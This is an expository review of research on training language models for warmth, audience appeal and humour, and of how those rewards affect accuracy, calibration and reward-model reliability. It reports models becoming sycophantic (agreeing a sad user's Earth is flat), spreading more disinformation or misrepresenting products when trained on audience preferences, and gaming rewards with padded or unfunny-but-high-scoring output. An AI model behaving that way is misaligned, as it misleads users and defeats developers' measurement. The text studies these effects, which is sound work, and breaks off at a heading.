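Even if raters give up some accuracy for interest, a developer also needs to know how training changes the model. LaMDA's answers became better grounded after training that included interest labels, but that training also rewarded sense and specificity. Models trained to be warm and models trained to win over an audience provide more direct evidence. Warmth and audience appeal are not the same as wit, but an answer can have either without being right.

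### Models trained to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, define warmth as the degree to which a model's answers lead users to infer good intentions. They took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers: two sizes of Meta's Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

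The 2025 preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o. It had to express empathy, offer reassurance, validate the user's feelings and write as if to a trusted friend, while keeping every fact, adding little length and avoiding emojis. The closest the instructions come to wit is an informal style with an occasional aside.

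The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests:

| Test | Subject | Average rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

Before warmth training, the models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that the training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably includes the harder conditions described below.

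The Oxford Internet Institute's web page about the study, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives an example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a hoax. A warm model instead called coughing "an interesting response" and "fascinating". A rater asked only whether the answer was interesting might well say yes.

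### Sadness, false beliefs and a cold control

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. When users said they were sad, the gap in error rates between warm and original models grew from 7.43 percentage points to 11.9. When users expressed admiration for the model, it shrank to 5.24. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In the article's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

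Standard tests showed little of this. Warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a mathematics test. The exception was the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports a similar pattern for chatbots instructed to be more or less sycophantic, or eager to tell users what they want to hear. On questions that contained a misconception, the less sycophantic chatbot gave the more accurate answer 68% of the time and the more sycophantic one 23%. On open-ended questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and the instructions hardly affected the chatbots' MMLU scores.

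Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth was responsible for the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm models, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions.

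The control is good evidence that the style mattered, although the cold answers may have differed from the warm ones in more than warmth. Length explains little of the effect. The warm models' answers were shorter than the original models' (734 characters against 877), and shorter answers were slightly less accurate, but adjusting for length only reduced the estimated effect from 7.43 points to 6.99. Instructing a model to be warm, with no extra training, also tended to increase errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

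### Would wit have the same effect?

The warm answers used for training were meant to keep the facts of the originals, so an answer can be both warm and true. The extra errors appeared when the models answered new questions. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and that models learn to do the same from human writing. They also suggest that raters in earlier training may have preferred warmth to correctness. The warmth training itself used no ratings or reward model, so raters could have contributed only through that earlier training.

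A model can be funny while correcting a user, as with the old joke that if the Earth were flat, cats would have pushed everything off it by now. So the part of the damage that comes from agreeing with people may not carry over to training for humor. But comic writers often exaggerate and invent details, and a model trained to be funny could learn to do that instead.

There is little direct evidence on humour, and other personas have no consistent effect on accuracy across models. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares models' accuracy with and without instructions to adopt one of ten personas, such as a professor. A small Llama model gained 10.4 points on average, with every persona adding at least about 8 points and the professor adding the most, 12.8. A model specially trained on African material lost five or six points with every persona, and GPT-OSS 120B changed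 by only 0.3. A humorous persona could therefore raise one model's accuracy and lower another's, so a result from a single model would not settle the question.

### Moloch's Bargain: training on what an audience prefers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on an audience's choices instead of a particular style. The title refers to competitive gains that come with a loss of honesty or safety in the model.

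In El and Zou's social media experiment, a model wrote posts based on a news article. Twenty simulated readers, each played by a small version of GPT-4o with a different biography, compared two posts, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained one version of the model to imitate the posts that most readers chose. They trained another to also predict the readers' comments, which could teach it why a post had won. They used 1,024 articles for training and another 1,024 for testing, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation.

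| Model | Training | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning posts | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen3-8B | Winning posts and comments | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning posts | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Winning posts and comments | 52.4% | 5.53% |

The abstract of "Moloch's Bargain" reports 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. The disinformation figure is for Qwen, which went from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%, or about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's posts also became more popular, but its disinformation fell by 29%. Training a model to please an audience therefore didn't always make it less accurate, even though accuracy wasn't rewarded.

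El and Zou's other two experiments, on sales pitches and election messages, look worse. Every harmful behaviour they measured became more common in both models, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In the election messages, disinformation rose by 22–27%, for example from 5.70% to 6.97% for Qwen trained on winning messages.

One of the sales results doesn't fit the idea that models trade honesty for sales. After training on winning pitches, Qwen misrepresented products in 1.43% of its pitches, up from 0.91%, but the audience preferred the new pitches to the old ones only 50.08% of the time. Some of the increase in misrepresentation may therefore come from the extra training itself. A control like the cold models, perhaps trained on randomly chosen pitches, would help to measure that.

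Some errors may also appear because the posts become more specific after training, which can make them both more informative and more often wrong. Before training, a model's post about a bombing in Quetta gave no casualty figures. The version trained on winning posts correctly reported at least 78 deaths, and the version that also learned from comments reported 80.

El and Zou had people check GPT-4o's verdicts on harmful content, but they tested the messages' appeal on real people only for sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The engagement figures for social media come entirely from simulated readers. Those readers weren't asked which post was wittier, so they may have responded to humour, outrage or concrete detail. They also had no article to check the posts against. The experiment is better evidence about rewarding overall appeal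 than about adding a separate entertainment score, which a developer could combine with a reward for accuracy.

### Raters' penalty on uncertainty

None of these results concern calibration, which can get worse even if accuracy doesn't. The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF for expressing uncertainty or deflecting is one reason to expect worse calibration. But that penalty combines admitting ignorance with dodging the question, and raters could reasonably dislike dodging.

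Movva and colleagues, who reported that penalty, also found that definitive, unqualified answers won 8 points more often on Reddit, while answers asserting definite opinions won 8 points less often in PRISM, which covers contentious subjects. Raters' attitude to confidence seems to vary with the topic. The team had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so these figures don't measure how raters treat doubt about a plain fact.

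In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters preferred plain statements, with no comment on how sure the writer was, to both hedges and added confidence.

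Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that the plain one is preferred more than 99% of the time, which is much stronger than the raters' own preference. The gap may be exaggerated because reward models don't usually score half-finished answers, but it suggests that a mild dislike of hedging in the data can become a severe penalty in training.

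Readers tend to treat plain statements as confident ones, though. In a trivia game, 25 people decided whether to rely on an AI assistant or look up the answer, after seeing only how its reply began. They relied on it about 90% of the time when it sounded certain and about as often when it made a plain statement. When it hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A witty answer that leaves out its caveat to protect the punchline will probably sound confident to most readers.

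Overconfidence also had lasting effects. Zhou and colleagues ran other games of 50 questions each, in which players got feedback after every decision. The assistant misstated its confidence on five of the first 20 questions and was well calibrated after that. In the later, well-calibrated rounds, players made the right decision 86% of the time if the assistant had earlier been overconfident, compared with 98% if it had been underconfident.

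Zhou and colleagues accept that the right amount of hedging depends on the use. A model deployed for entertainment could sound certain on weaker evidence than one doing critical work. A developer could adjust hedging for each request in the same way, but this is harder when one answer is meant to both entertain and inform.

### Kimi K2's scoring rules

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025 and has since followed with Kimi K3, learned partly from rules that included engagement. For mathematics and similar tasks, Moonshot could check the answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, it had K2 act as a critic and compare its own answers in pairs. The critic applied three core rules:

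- **Clarity and relevance:** An answer should be succinct, address what the user wants and, when the user needs a choice, give a single clear one.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement:** It should keep the conversation flowing, offer relevant observations or insights, use follow-up questions judiciously and suit its tone to the situation.
- **Objective and grounded interaction:** It should stick to the substance of the request, without flattering the user or commenting on the question.

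The engagement rule resembles LaMDA's interestingness label because it rewards insight, though it doesn't mention wit. It also gives little credit to the Venus answer that holds back its best fact. Moonshot added two further rules to prevent reward hacking. They block some of the easiest ways to seem engaging by banning opening compliments such as "Good question!" and sentences explaining why the answer is good.

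Moonshot also states that its rules prohibit disclaimers and hedging, such as "I might be wrong", although neither of the two bans it published covers them. It says such phrases can express humility but often add no information or are only for show. Moonshot acknowledges that this ban, combined with the preference for a single clear answer, may favour responses that sound confident, so K2 "may occasionally overstate certainty" when a question is ambiguous or needs a more cautious answer. It suggests that later versions could treat calibrated uncertainty more carefully.

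So Moonshot's warning is about the ban on hedging and the preference for decisive answers, not the engagement rule. A developer could keep that rule and drop the ban. But the two may tend to occur together, since people who want lively answers are often impatient with caveats.

To protect accuracy, Moonshot trained a separate model to detect sentences making factual claims that the material given to K2 didn't support, and used its output as a reward. It also kept updating the critic with results from tasks that had checkable answers. K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stay faithful to supplied documents, compared with 68.3 for DeepSeek-V3, another open-weight model. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, K2 answered 31.0% correctly, compared with 42.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The models differ in too many ways for these scores to show the effect of the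 engagement rule.

The scores also don't measure calibration. If a model gets only 31% of such questions right, many of its answers would be more useful to the reader with an "I might be wrong."

### Telling caution from evasion

More recent scoring systems treat hedging differently. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method for writing and refining scoring criteria, with a step that flags criteria a weak, evasive answer could pass, including any that reward "I don't know" over reasonable assumptions and useful analysis. For example, it suggests replacing a requirement to label assumed values as assumptions with a requirement to state the assumed value and apply it consistently. This prevents a model from earning marks by refusing to do the work, but someone reading a loan calculation needs to know that the interest rate was a guess.

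*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a model write criteria from several professional points of view. As a linguist, the model is told to consider whether a hedge is appropriate caution or merely covers up uncertainty, and whether the answer's certainty is well calibrated. That distinction between hedges would suit a humour score better than a ban on hedging. An answer such as "Probably Ramaphosa, unless there has been an election since I last looked" could keep its marks for admitting doubt, while one with three sentences of general disclaimers could lose marks.

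### Where a trade-off could come from

If a model makes more mistakes after a developer adds a wit score, one possible cause is wit itself, either because accurate answers are harder to make funny or because the model associates comedy with invention. The warmth experiment is the best evidence for this kind of effect, because the models made more errors even though the training examples kept their facts and no rater or reward was involved.

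Another possible cause is that raters let charm influence their accuracy scores, as Hosking and colleagues' experiment suggests they might. This would also weaken any gate that relies on those scores.

The weights given to each score could also be responsible. With LaMDA's formula, a lively answer could win despite being less likely to make sense, even if every score was correct. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* describes how easily one score can rise at another's expense. Hiding parts of the conversation from a model made its replies more faithful to the source but less specific to the conversation, and hiding parts of the source had the opposite effect.

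Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, avoided a trade-off of this kind between accuracy and detail. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were correct, their model learned to give short answers with few facts. When they rewarded detail as well, it could still cheat. Asked who Leon Wildes was, one early version called him an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward has three parts:

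reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats a reference answer, otherwise 0)

T is the number of factual claims in the answer, F is the number that a search supports, and λ and μ are weights. Suppose a search supports all 9 claims in one answer and 27 of the 30 in another, and either both answers or neither beat the reference answer. The first term is higher for the short answer (0.90 against 0.87), but the logarithm is higher for the long one (3.33 against 2.30). The long answer therefore scores higher overall if λ is above about 0.03, despite its three unsupported claims.

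With the weights the team chose, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points over six tests, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. A judge model rated them at least as helpful overall as the original model's answers. This shows that a trade-off produced by one reward can disappear under another, though it doesn't show that wit and accuracy can rise together.

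### An experiment to separate the causes

These explanations lead to different remedies. If wit itself is the problem, the developer needs training examples that are both funny and careful, similar to the examples of warm but honest disagreement that Ibrahim and colleagues propose. If raters are the problem, someone else should judge accuracy. If the weighting is the problem, the developer can give wit less weight or count it only for correct answers.

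Three comparisons, all starting from the same model and using the same questions, could tell them apart:

| Compare | With | More errors in the first would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating witty versions of correct answers | Imitating plain versions of the same answers | Wit itself |
| Taking accuracy scores from raters who see the jokes | Taking them from fact-checkers, with the same weight on wit | Charm in the raters' accuracy scores |
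| Counting wit for every answer | Counting it only for answers that fact-checkers pass | The weights |

The second comparison changes only who judges accuracy, and the third changes only whether wit can make up for an error. If all three causes contribute, the comparisons would show roughly how much each one matters.

The researchers would also have to check that they had made the model witty and not just agreeable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) studies humour, defined as a preference for jokes, wordplay or a playful tone, separately from sycophancy, defined as telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true. *Steering at the Source* (2026) provides instructions for an AI judge to score an answer's humour from 0 to 100. The score is based on attempts to amuse, so people would still have to decide whether the jokes were funny.

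Some of the questions should come from users who are sad or mistaken, since standard tests missed most of the damage from warmth training. To measure calibration, the researchers could ask each model for the probability that its answer is right and compare that with how often its answers are right. They should also ask readers how sure each answer sounds, because a model could state a sensible probability when asked and still sound certain in every joke.

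## New Yorker captions and creative writing: data in which entertainment is the purpose

When someone asks for a joke or a short story, it makes sense to score how funny or original the answer is, and the answer often contains no facts to get wrong. Several large datasets consist of such requests. They show how reliably people and models can judge entertainment when they don't have to weigh it against accuracy, and whether training on those judgements makes a model more entertaining.

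### Rating captions

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. *Humor in AI* (Zhang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) released more than 250 million ratings of 2.2 million captions, collected over eight years from 365 of these contests. Voters on the contest's website rate a caption as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny", worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Like Humor Arena's comparisons, these ratings measure whether people find a joke funny.

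Raters find most of the captions unfunny. The average rating is 1.21, and even the ten best captions in a contest average 1.82, a little below "somewhat funny".

A typical contest has about 6,000 captions, so showing them all equally often would waste most of the votes on bad jokes. The website uses a bandit algorithm, a method for dividing attempts between options that have done well and options it has little information about. In the simplest version, it next shows the caption with the highest value of

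average rating + √(2 ln(4N²) / N)

where N is the number of ratings the caption already has. The second term favours captions with few ratings and shrinks as ratings come in. It is about 0.49 after 85 ratings, roughly what a caption in the bottom half receives, and 0.19 after 821, the average for the top 5%. A caption that averages 1.2 after 85 ratings therefore scores 1.69, and one that averages 1.8 after 821 ratings scores 1.99, so voters see the better caption again.

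This is a good way to find a winner, but it leaves the scores of weak captions less certain. To get clear preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained only on pairs of captions whose ratings were far apart relative to their uncertainty.

### What training on captions achieved

The team trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, in several ways and had each version write ten captions for each of 91 new cartoons. GPT-4 models then compared these with ten captions that had finished in the middle of the contest. The percentages show how often the model won:

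| Method | All ten captions together | Funniest caption from each side |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Imitating contestants | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Writing 50 captions and keeping the reward model's top ten | 35.7% | 10.4% |

Imitation made the model less funny, probably because most of the captions it imitated weren't very funny. Keeping the top ten improved the group as a whole, but the best joke was no better.

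RLHF used the same reward model and did worse. Over 50 rounds of one training run, the average reward rose from 0.006 to 0.259, but the win rate for the ten captions as a group rose from 17% to 25% in the first ten rounds and then fell to 5%. The reward model could pick the better of two existing captions about 74% of the time, but the language model soon learned to write captions that scored well and weren't funny. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small change of wording can ruin a joke, and that the reward model makes mistakes on captions unlike those in its training data. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) also reports that trials of the usual RLHF algorithm on stories were unsuccessful.

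Direct preference optimisation learns only from captions that people wrote, which may be why it did better. It also made the model's captions more varied, raising their score for difference in meaning from 0.53 to 0.71, close to the 0.75 for contestants' captions. Preference training can reduce variety through typicality bias, but it evidently doesn't have to when the data contain many different winning answers to the same prompt.

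Larger models did much better, even without caption training. The results for Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models in the study, depended heavily on the judge. Against the ten top-rated human captions, its captions won 54% of the time with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 34% with crowdworkers and 1.6% with a former cartoon editor of the magazine. The editor found the human captions better phrased and more concise. For a cartoon of aliens in a shopping mall, Claude's caption was "Let's hit the food court first. I'm craving some Jupiter fries." The human winner was "Do you think death rays would be considered electronics or sporting goods?"

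Current models may well write better captions than Claude 3 Opus. The disagreement between judges matters more here, because a developer could report a humour score of 54% or 1.6% for the same jokes, depending on the judge.

### Teaching a model one audience's taste

Describing the audience to a model might be an easy way to get the right judge. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*. They gave it pairs of captions, one from the top ten and one ranked around 1,000th, and asked which was funnier. It agreed with the voters on 73.5% of a sample of 200 pairs. They then told it to judge as one of nine personas, including a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who created the contest. Agreement ranged from 71.5% to 76.5%. The Mankoff persona made no difference. The best persona, a female lawyer, raised agreement by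 three points, or six pairs, which could easily happen by chance with nine personas tried.

Training on the voters' choices worked far better than prompting. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on only 5,580 pairs from 279 cartoons, and its agreement on the full test rose to 82.4%, from 67.3% with the best prompting. On harder pairs, where one caption ranked in the thirties and the other just above 300th, agreement rose from 53.9% to 63.2%.

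Five experts on the contest judged a smaller set of similar pairs and agreed with the voters on an average of 78% of the easier pairs and 61.6% of the harder ones. Mankoff himself agreed most often, at 85.3% and 68%. These figures measure how well someone predicts the voters' taste, so an expert with different taste would score lower without being wrong about what is funny.

The experiment suggests that developers who want to please a particular audience need ratings from that audience, though perhaps only a few thousand pairs. However, it tested judging rather than writing, and the RLHF run with Mistral shows that a model trained against a fairly good judge can still get less funny.

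### When the audience changes

Humour ratings from one audience may be a poor guide to another. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, trained small preference models on three collections of jokes: one with votes from Reddit, one with judgements from assessors hired through the company Scale AI, and one with choices by visitors to Humor Arena. A language model first compared each pair of jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humour, and the preference model learned how much each feature mattered. They then tested each preference model on all three collections, where guessing would give 50%:

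| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit predicted Reddit's votes well but was almost useless on the other two collections. The models trained on those transferred better, so some preferences seem to be shared. Clear punchlines and subverted expectations mattered in all three.

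The collections differ in more than their audiences. Humor Arena has machine-written one-liners, the Scale AI collection mixes human and machine jokes, and Reddit votes also depend on when people saw a post. The Scale AI model did better on Reddit than on its own collection, which suggests the Scale AI assessors' choices were harder to predict. To isolate the effect of the audience, researchers would need different groups to rate the same jokes.

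People within one group disagree too. Tikhonov and Ivanov cite research on puns in which agreement between raters was only moderate, about 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average humour score can therefore be the same for a joke that everyone finds mildly amusing and one that half the raters love and half dislike.

When asked which of two jokes was better, a language model agreed with people on 41% of the Reddit pairs, 32% of the Scale AI pairs and 37% of the Humor Arena pairs, all worse than guessing. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain why. The model may prefer jokes that people dislike, or the researchers' scoring may count unusable replies as errors. Either way, developers should check an AI judge of humour against the intended audience's preferences before relying on it.

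### LitBench: popular stories

Stories are harder to judge than captions because wit is only one of many things that can make a story good. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training and 2,480 for testing.

Upvotes depend on more than quality, so the team filtered the pairs. They kept only pairs in which both stories had at least ten upvotes and the winner had a clear lead. The winner also had to be the later post, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes. Longer stories won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the team removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

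The filtering helped. A small reward model trained on a much larger set without the timing rule reached only about 65% on the test. Without the length rule, it reached about 70% and was strongly biased toward the longer story.

Among models not specially trained for the task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge, agreeing with readers 73% of the time. Two kinds of trained reward model reached 78%. One gave each story a score under the Bradley–Terry model, and the other read both stories and named the better one. Training the second kind to write out its reasoning first lowered agreement to 72%.

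Explanations had mixed effects on caption judging as well. GPT-4o agreed with voters more often when Zhou and colleagues gave it joke explanations written by o1-preview, a stronger reasoning model, but slightly less often when it used its own. A poor explanation may distract a judge from a preference it could otherwise predict.

Fein and colleagues also found that witty, ironic or darkly humorous dialogue was among the better predictors of which stories won, along with characters' inner thoughts and stories that comment on themselves. When they read 50 pairs, they found that winners often had a twist or surprising humour. In one very short story, a singer performs to thunderous applause, then picks up the shampoo and washes her hair. However, LitBench has no separate score for wit.

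The reward model was much less useful on new stories by AI. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 prompts, then used the reward model to choose the best and worst for each. Crowdworkers preferred the story it ranked best to the one it ranked worst only 56.4% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.26, while 78% corresponds to 1.27. The AI stories may have been more alike, and the crowdworkers may not share the forum's taste. Five other writing tests mostly compared edited drafts. The reward model scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

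### Can a rating form describe the taste?

To score entertainment separately, raters need instructions on what to look for. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* measures how much of people's taste written criteria can capture. The researchers used AI to find criteria that predicted people's choices, then compared them with a model trained directly on the texts and choices.

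On story upvotes, the criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, and the trained model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria achieved about 57% of the trained model's improvement over chance. On joke upvotes, they achieved about 85%. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were misdirection followed by a reveal, and how likely people were to share the joke.

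This is encouraging for a humour scale with detailed instructions, but the criteria came from studying one community's votes. A short instruction to score wit from 1 to 5 might capture much less. For stories, training directly on readers' choices seems safer than relying on a rating form.

### Creative Preference Optimization

*Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) tried to train for originality in general. Its dataset, MuCE, has more than 200,000 responses that people wrote for creativity tests, such as finding a new use for a rope or completing a sentence. At least two people rated each response. The researchers dropped the less consistent raters and trained only on responses on which all the remaining raters agreed. This gave 42,058 pairs in English but removed disagreements that may reflect real differences in taste.

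They computed four scores for the winning response in each pair and scaled each from 0 to 1:

- **Diversity:** its average distance in meaning from the other winning responses to the same prompt.
- **Novelty:** how far the average distance in meaning between its words differs from the figure for those other responses.
- **Surprise:** how improbable another language model finds the response, given the prompt.
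- **Quality:** the score from an existing reward model.

These metrics don't measure whether anyone enjoyed the response. The teapot answer about Venus would get a high surprise score because it is nearly meaningless. The novelty formula also ignores the direction of the difference, so a response whose words are unusually similar can count as novel.

The scores affect how much the model learns from a pair, but not which response wins. In direct preference optimisation, each pair contributes a loss, a number that training tries to reduce by making the winner more likely relative to the loser. Ismayilzada and colleagues multiply that loss by a weight:

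weight = λd × diversity + λn × novelty + λs × surprise + λq × quality

The developer chooses each λ. If λd is 1 and the others are 0, the method is the same as an earlier one by Chung and colleagues, which gave more weight to stories that differed from others written for the same prompt. They used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model whose stories were about as varied as people's and about as good as GPT-4o's.

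Two pairs from training data published by CNCL-Penn-State show the effect. Both concern a problem faced by a student who works at a pizzeria. On a scale from 10 to 50 for originality, raters gave the winners 34 and 50 and both losers 24.

| Winner's originality rating | Diversity | Novelty | Surprise | Quality | Weight if every λ is 1 | Weight without quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 2.17 | 1.69 |
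| 50 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 1.52 | 1.03 |

With every λ at 1, the first pair initially has about 1.4 times as much influence on training as the second, although people found the second pair's winner much more original. Without the quality score, the first pair has about 1.6 times as much influence. The computed scores can therefore conflict with the human judgement they are supposed to strengthen.

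Only winners' scores count, so an unusual response that raters rejected gains nothing from being unusual. The same approach could be useful outside creative tasks. If accuracy decided which answer won, a developer could use an interest score so that the model learns more from accurate answers that are also interesting. That would be safer than adding interest to the reward, though the model might still pick up lively habits that cause errors on other questions.

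### What the judges preferred

Each of Ismayilzada and colleagues' models did best on the measure used to train it, partly because it had learned to score well on that measure. The researchers also asked 15 people to compare responses for creativity, without telling them that AI had written the responses. The model trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat every other model, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality score made it slightly less successful.

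The study was small, with 320 comparisons on four unfinished sentences, and the raters agreed moderately (0.46). The researchers also used their computed scores to choose which responses the raters saw, so the result may not hold for typical responses.

One example shows why raters might welcome the change. Asked to complete "At a sleepover we...", GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote about building a fort from pillows or blankets. The model trained for all three qualities wrote about building a rollercoaster out of air mattresses. A version trained only for surprise suggested that the guests operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland.

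### Should the score affect only creative prompts?

A developer could limit the use of these data to requests for jokes, stories or new ideas. That seems a sensible starting point, because the raters were never asked to consider whether a response was true, and a vote for the death-ray caption doesn't show how the voter would want a model to explain kidney disease.

Restricting the training prompts doesn't restrict the effects, because the same network answers every kind of question. Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models were more likely to give unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that didn't ask for them. Some of the training data came from tests of malicious creativity, such as thinking of ways to take revenge, so originality itself may not have been the cause. Still, the result suggests that habits from creative training can appear where they aren't wanted.

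There is less evidence on factual answers. Zhang and colleagues didn't report whether caption training changed their models' accuracy on factual questions, and Fein and colleagues trained models to judge writing, not to produce it. Ismayilzada and colleagues did test some factual prompts, such as "List a capital city in Africa", but they scored the answers for novelty and for quality according to a reward model. A model that answered "Lagos" might score as more novel than one that always answered "Nairobi", even though Lagos is no longer Nigeria's capital. The warmth experiments give a reason to worry that caption training could make factual answers less accurate, but those models learned from ordinary conversations, which are much closer to factual questions than cartoon captions are.

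Researchers could test directly, at fairly low cost, whether a preference for humour makes a model less reliable on facts. They could train one copy of a model to prefer funny captions over unfunny ones, and another on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random, so that only the first learned to prefer the funny ones. If the first copy then made more mistakes on factual questions, or stated more confidence in its wrong answers, the preference for humour would be the likely cause.

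Developers can also avoid much of the risk. Zhang and Ismayilzada's teams both used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. A company could load the additional parameters only for creative requests. Or it could have the unchanged model write many drafts and use a humour model to choose one, which wouldn't affect the model's answers to other questions. Tikhonov and Ivanov did this with 50 drafts per joke and came first in the English and Chinese parts of a 2026 humour competition.

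Both approaches require the system to recognise a creative request, but some requests are both creative and factual. Someone might want a funny wedding speech with the right dates in it, or a song that teaches children how vaccines work. For these requests, the humour score should count only if the response is accurate. Using entertainment scores only for creative prompts would also leave ordinary explanations as dull as before, the problem LaMDA's interestingness score was meant to address.

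## Pebble ML's humour reward: what a machine-scored measure of wit lets through

Cartoon captions are jokes that somebody asked for, but a developer who wants a model to be good company in other conversations has to score replies to people who wanted something else, such as help with a spreadsheet. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) describes an attempt at Pebble ML to do this without live human raters. Larson designed two automatic scores for wit, tested whether fake jokes could score well, and trained a model on one of the two scores.

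### An office task and two scores

Two models work together on an everyday job, such as sorting a supply closet or debugging a spreadsheet. The one in training is a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters. Its instructions are to reply naturally in one or two sentences, and they don't mention being funny. Its partner is scheduled to tease, joke, complain, swear or point out an odd detail on about half of its turns. The trained model therefore has many openings for a joke, but it can always get on with the task instead.

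The first score tested for replies that are unexpected but still make sense. The system predicted an ordinary reply and predicted another while expecting a twist. It turned both predictions and the actual reply into lists of numbers and measured the distances between them. A reply passed if it differed enough from the ordinary prediction and was closer to the one with the twist. Suppose the partner finds eleven staplers and no staples. The ordinary prediction might be "Let's order some more", and the twist might be that the staplers ate the staples. The reply "Well, they do look full" should then pass.

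The second score estimated how likely a listener was to laugh. A separate audience model continued the conversation as the other participant, and the score rose with the probability that the model's next message would begin with laughter.

### Nonsense passed the surprise test

Larson tried to fool the first score by shuffling the words of some replies. The test passed 13 of 50 shuffled replies and only 12 of 50 witty ones, so it didn't distinguish wit from nonsense.

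Larson then measured fluency using the probability that a chat model gave each reply. This separated the shuffled replies from the real ones perfectly, but when Larson combined a fluency filter with the surprise test, the combination also rejected some witty replies. Larson dropped the combination, which had also failed broader checks on whether it agreed with a separate judge and whether it usefully distinguished between attempts at the same conversation.

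The filter makes this mistake because language models often assign low probability to witty replies, so a cutoff strict enough to remove nonsense can also remove wit. Rewarding fluency would also push a model towards familiar wording, as typicality bias does.

People can distinguish novelty from funniness if they can rate the two separately. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, raters scored popular comedy answers that had been moved to topics they didn't fit. These answers got 2.38 out of 4 for novelty, slightly more than the 2.32 for middling answers to the right topic, but only 0.68 for funniness, compared with 1.91 for the middling answers.

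### What "Haha!" is worth

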